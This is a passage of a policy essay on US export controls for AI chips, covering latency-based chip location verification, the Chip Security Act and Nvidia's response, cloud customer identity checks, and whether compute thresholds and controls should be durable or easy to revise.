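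Each landmark's reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes ways to combine such estimates, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) puts the usual precision at country level. That is enough for most export rules and reveals little about a customer's business.

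A chip's owner can delay replies, but this only makes the chip look further away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that private fibre lines can shorten delays and mislead a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds. Calculating distance from the speed of light, as above, prevents this but makes every circle larger. A stolen key is a more serious problem, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by physical differences in the hardware instead. In small tests only, their method correctly identified up to 100% of chips.

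The method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network. It cannot detect diversion during shipping, when most smuggling happens, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A smuggled chip may never reply. A missing reply can prompt an inspection, but the chip may instead be broken or in a data centre cut off from the internet. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that reports its location correctly.

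Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors dummy machines with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They also suggest randomly asking owners to deliver a particular chip to a nearby American embassy within a day or two.

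Delay checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The estimates come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that has promoted the idea since 2024, but Nvidia could easily pay even if the true cost were ten times higher.

### Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The original text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced AI chips before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. As an incentive for exporters, the bill suggested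 that better tracking could allow larger shipments to more countries, and it called for the department to recommend looser controls for chips with approved security features.

Nvidia attacked built-in controls that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a switch for disabling chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with a spare key for the government. It accepts optional software that customers control, and does not mention location checks. China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, so the company was probably trying to reassure Chinese customers as well as influence Congress.

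The Clipper comparison fits a kill switch better than a location check, which gives nobody access to a customer's data. But Nvidia had reason to suspect that some supporters wanted more than location checks. The 2025 bill directed officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had discussed remotely locking or slowing chips as a future possibility.

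The sponsors later added a clause saying that the Act does not require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document supporting the bill, claims that the Act forbids both. The sentence it quotes is weaker, because officials may still be free to ask for a kill switch under other powers even if the Act does not require one.

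The sponsors made other concessions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. It also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which probably made it easier to comply without changing the chip. Supporters say companies could use regular audits for data centres with no internet connection.

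In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring data centres and said that its chips had no hardware tracking. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' trade group to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed the Chip Security Act. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

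Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed the story. Nvidia's own product makes Foster's account believable. The trade association still had a point, because software that works for willing customers may fail against smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns that attackers could exploit the location feature.

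The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 despite these objections (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). A week earlier, Cotton and Huizenga, the lead sponsors, had asked the Commerce Department to start using some of the bill's measures without waiting for Congress (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

Nvidia released its software, Fleet Intelligence, to all data-centre customers that spring. Nvidia says its cryptographic identity check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so the check does not cover the H100 or H200.

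In early November 2026 Nvidia began requiring South-East Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to be official partners, who get preferential access to chips. The software did not share locations with Nvidia or the American government by default, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). On 30 November, the day before Huang faced questions from House committees, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing power. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these firms must use the software to verify their chips for Commerce Department audits.

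The software still has limited coverage. Nvidia said it was monitoring more than 100,000 chips, but BIS had approved almost nine times that number for Chinese buyers alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who do not comply.

Nvidia probably changed its position more for political than technical reasons, since it had privately demonstrated its tracking method a year earlier. It has also conceded less than it seems, because it still rejects kill switches and the final bill reportedly allows its approach. According to Eastland, the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence offers both. Like the other chip bills, the bill was due to go into the NDAA.

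Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. Owners would need a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would check its licence before connecting. Nvidia is likely to fight this bill much harder, because the government could in effect switch off a chip by withholding its licence.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

The main American plan for checking cloud customers began on 19 January 2021, President Trump's last full day in office. He gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and record details such as their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The order was a response to hackers who rented American servers under false names.

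President Biden kept the order, but the department took three years to propose a rule. In October 2023 Biden also told the department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule proposed in January 2024 combined these reports with the identity checks and covered foreign resellers of American cloud services too.

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that customer identity checks would be expensive, force them to collect sensitive data and drive foreign customers to competitors abroad. They also doubted that the checks would catch criminals with stolen identities. These objections are good ones for small accounts, which a hacker can open within minutes in many countries, but much weaker for AI training, where a customer may spend millions of dollars and usually negotiates a contract first.

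The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. On his first day back, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the instruction behind the training reports, but he left his own 2021 order in place. By then that order had been in force through two changes of president, and no cloud company had been required to check a customer under it.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 instead puts the duty on companies that supply chips to foreign data centres. National Law Review adds that these suppliers should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and must warn the data centre that it may need a licence if it later changes how it uses the chips.

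The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how customers use computing power over time. This shift creates continuing work for companies, because a check before the sale cannot identify a customer who arrives a year later. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors also examine how much capacity cloud companies give each customer.

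Nvidia has also set its own conditions. In the summer of 2026, it told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. It reportedly gave this instruction only by word of mouth, so outsiders would struggle to check whether Nvidia enforces it. Nvidia now supports a law to back the remote-access rule. That law would also bind its competitors, so Nvidia would not lose customers to them by being stricter.

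### Why computing thresholds age

A fixed limit on hardware catches more ordinary products as chips improve, which is why the government kept raising its computer limits in the 1990s. A fixed limit on training computation has the opposite problem, because better training methods let more of the capable models fall below it.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two years allow three halvings, so at that rate the same performance would need far less computation by January 2027:

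10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

A developer could then match the models BIS had in mind with an eighth of the computation, and export the weights without a licence. DeepSeek's V3 was an early sign of the problem. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the limit, according to a standard estimate that multiplies six operations by the 37 billion parameters the model uses at a time and by its 14.8 trillion units of training text. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by running it for longer, which a limit on training does not count.

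This weakness helped opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would also have made data centres identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This suggests that the duties in SB 1047 were a bigger obstacle than the compute threshold.

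Lawmakers and officials can plan for a number to age in several ways:

- They can let an agency change it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, but the European Commission can amend the figure.
- They can use a ratio. BIS's January 2026 rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number shipped to American customers, and faster chips do not make that ratio obsolete.
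- They can schedule reviews. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act requires annual assessments of new security features for several years. It also covers successors to today's classification numbers, so BIS could not exempt chips by renumbering them.
- They can set an end date, as Congress may do with its 18-month ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

How a limit should be updated depends on its purpose. A limit meant to keep China a certain distance behind the best American chips should rise as those chips improve, but one meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient, because the ability is no less dangerous when chips get faster. A formula that automatically raised every limit would therefore work for the first kind but defeat the purpose of the second.

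### What could make a control last?

The best evidence for what makes controls last favours writing them into statute. Congress kept satellites under strict control for 14 years by passing a law that moved them to the munitions list. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the AI OVERWATCH Act could likewise make it harder for later administrations to loosen chip controls. But a statute that only tells an agency to write rules is much weaker. BIS, for example, was slow to respond when Congress instructed it in 2018 to act on emerging technologies. The Chip Security Act also depends on an agency, the Commerce Department, which could accept weak tracking methods.

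Issuing a control early matters less, because BIS can delete an export control no matter when it was issued. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 outlasted the AI Diffusion Rule, but so did the foundry rule, which was issued as late as the Diffusion Rule. Issuing a control early probably helps mainly by giving companies and allies time to adapt.

Dividing a policy into separate rules can protect the less controversial parts. The foundry rule, issued on its own, survived. But BIS had moved an older requirement for companies headquartered in China into the AI Diffusion Rule, and exporters spent a year unsure about it. Putting the less controversial parts in separate sections of one rule does not protect them from the Congressional Review Act. In Congress, however, combining measures can help. The chip bills have a better chance of becoming law as part of the NDAA than alone, because a president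 is reluctant to veto the defence act.

A control is harder to loosen once allies have adopted it, at least formally. The other Wassenaar members resisted American efforts to narrow the control on hacking tools, but the United States had not yet put that control into its own rules, so the agreement had little effect on American firms. Allies can also loosen their controls first, as the European Union did with encryption in 2000. Foreign governments and resellers would also have to cooperate for a register of chips to track resales abroad, as Avellar and Grunewald point out.

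A control can also last because companies have already paid to comply with it. Once a neocloud has installed Fleet Intelligence, a legal duty to use it adds little cost. The evidence from controls issued late in a presidency is mixed, because the foundry rule bound companies early and the vehicle ban did not, yet both survived. Companies also invest in products that avoid controls, which can create opposition to the controls, as Nvidia's stock of H20s did.

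Firms that gain from a control can help defend it. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply, which sells location checks, and other companies signed a letter in June 2026 supporting the Chip Security Act. But such support often fails. Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have benefited Microsoft and Amazon, and Anthropic's support did not save the AI Diffusion Rule. Relying on these firms is also risky, because a company that sells compliance services has reason to defend a control even after it stops being useful.

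### The case for easy revision

A durable control is valuable only if it is a good one, and officials often cannot know in advance whether it is. The president had to wait for Congress before loosening satellite controls, even after the Defense and State departments had endorsed the change.

When controls are easy to revise, regulators can also tighten them quickly. BIS took only a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. If Congress had written the 2022 limit on connection speed into law, Nvidia could have kept selling those chips until both chambers agreed on a new limit.

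The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act shows how a statute can lock in a mistake. It requires location techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which, read literally, ties the basic requirement to the technology available when the bill becomes law. Officials could add better methods, such as hardware fingerprints, through a second set of requirements, but the bill allows up to three years for that. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in the original method, the department might be unable to drop it quickly without breaking the law.

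But easy revision helps any administration, whether or not its policy is right. BIS relaxed its policy on H200 sales to China in one day in January 2026, and a later president could reverse that just as fast. Companies that build data centres to last for years cannot plan around such changes, and neither can the allied governments that Washington asks to adopt matching controls.

A reasonable compromise would put the purpose of a control and the duty to verify compliance into statute, and leave the numbers and technical methods to BIS. BIS could tighten a control immediately but would have to publish its reasons and wait before loosening one. Presidents sent Congress incomplete reports on computer limits, and the limits still rose, so the new requirement would need a penalty for inadequate reports, such as keeping the old limit in force until Congress receives a complete one.
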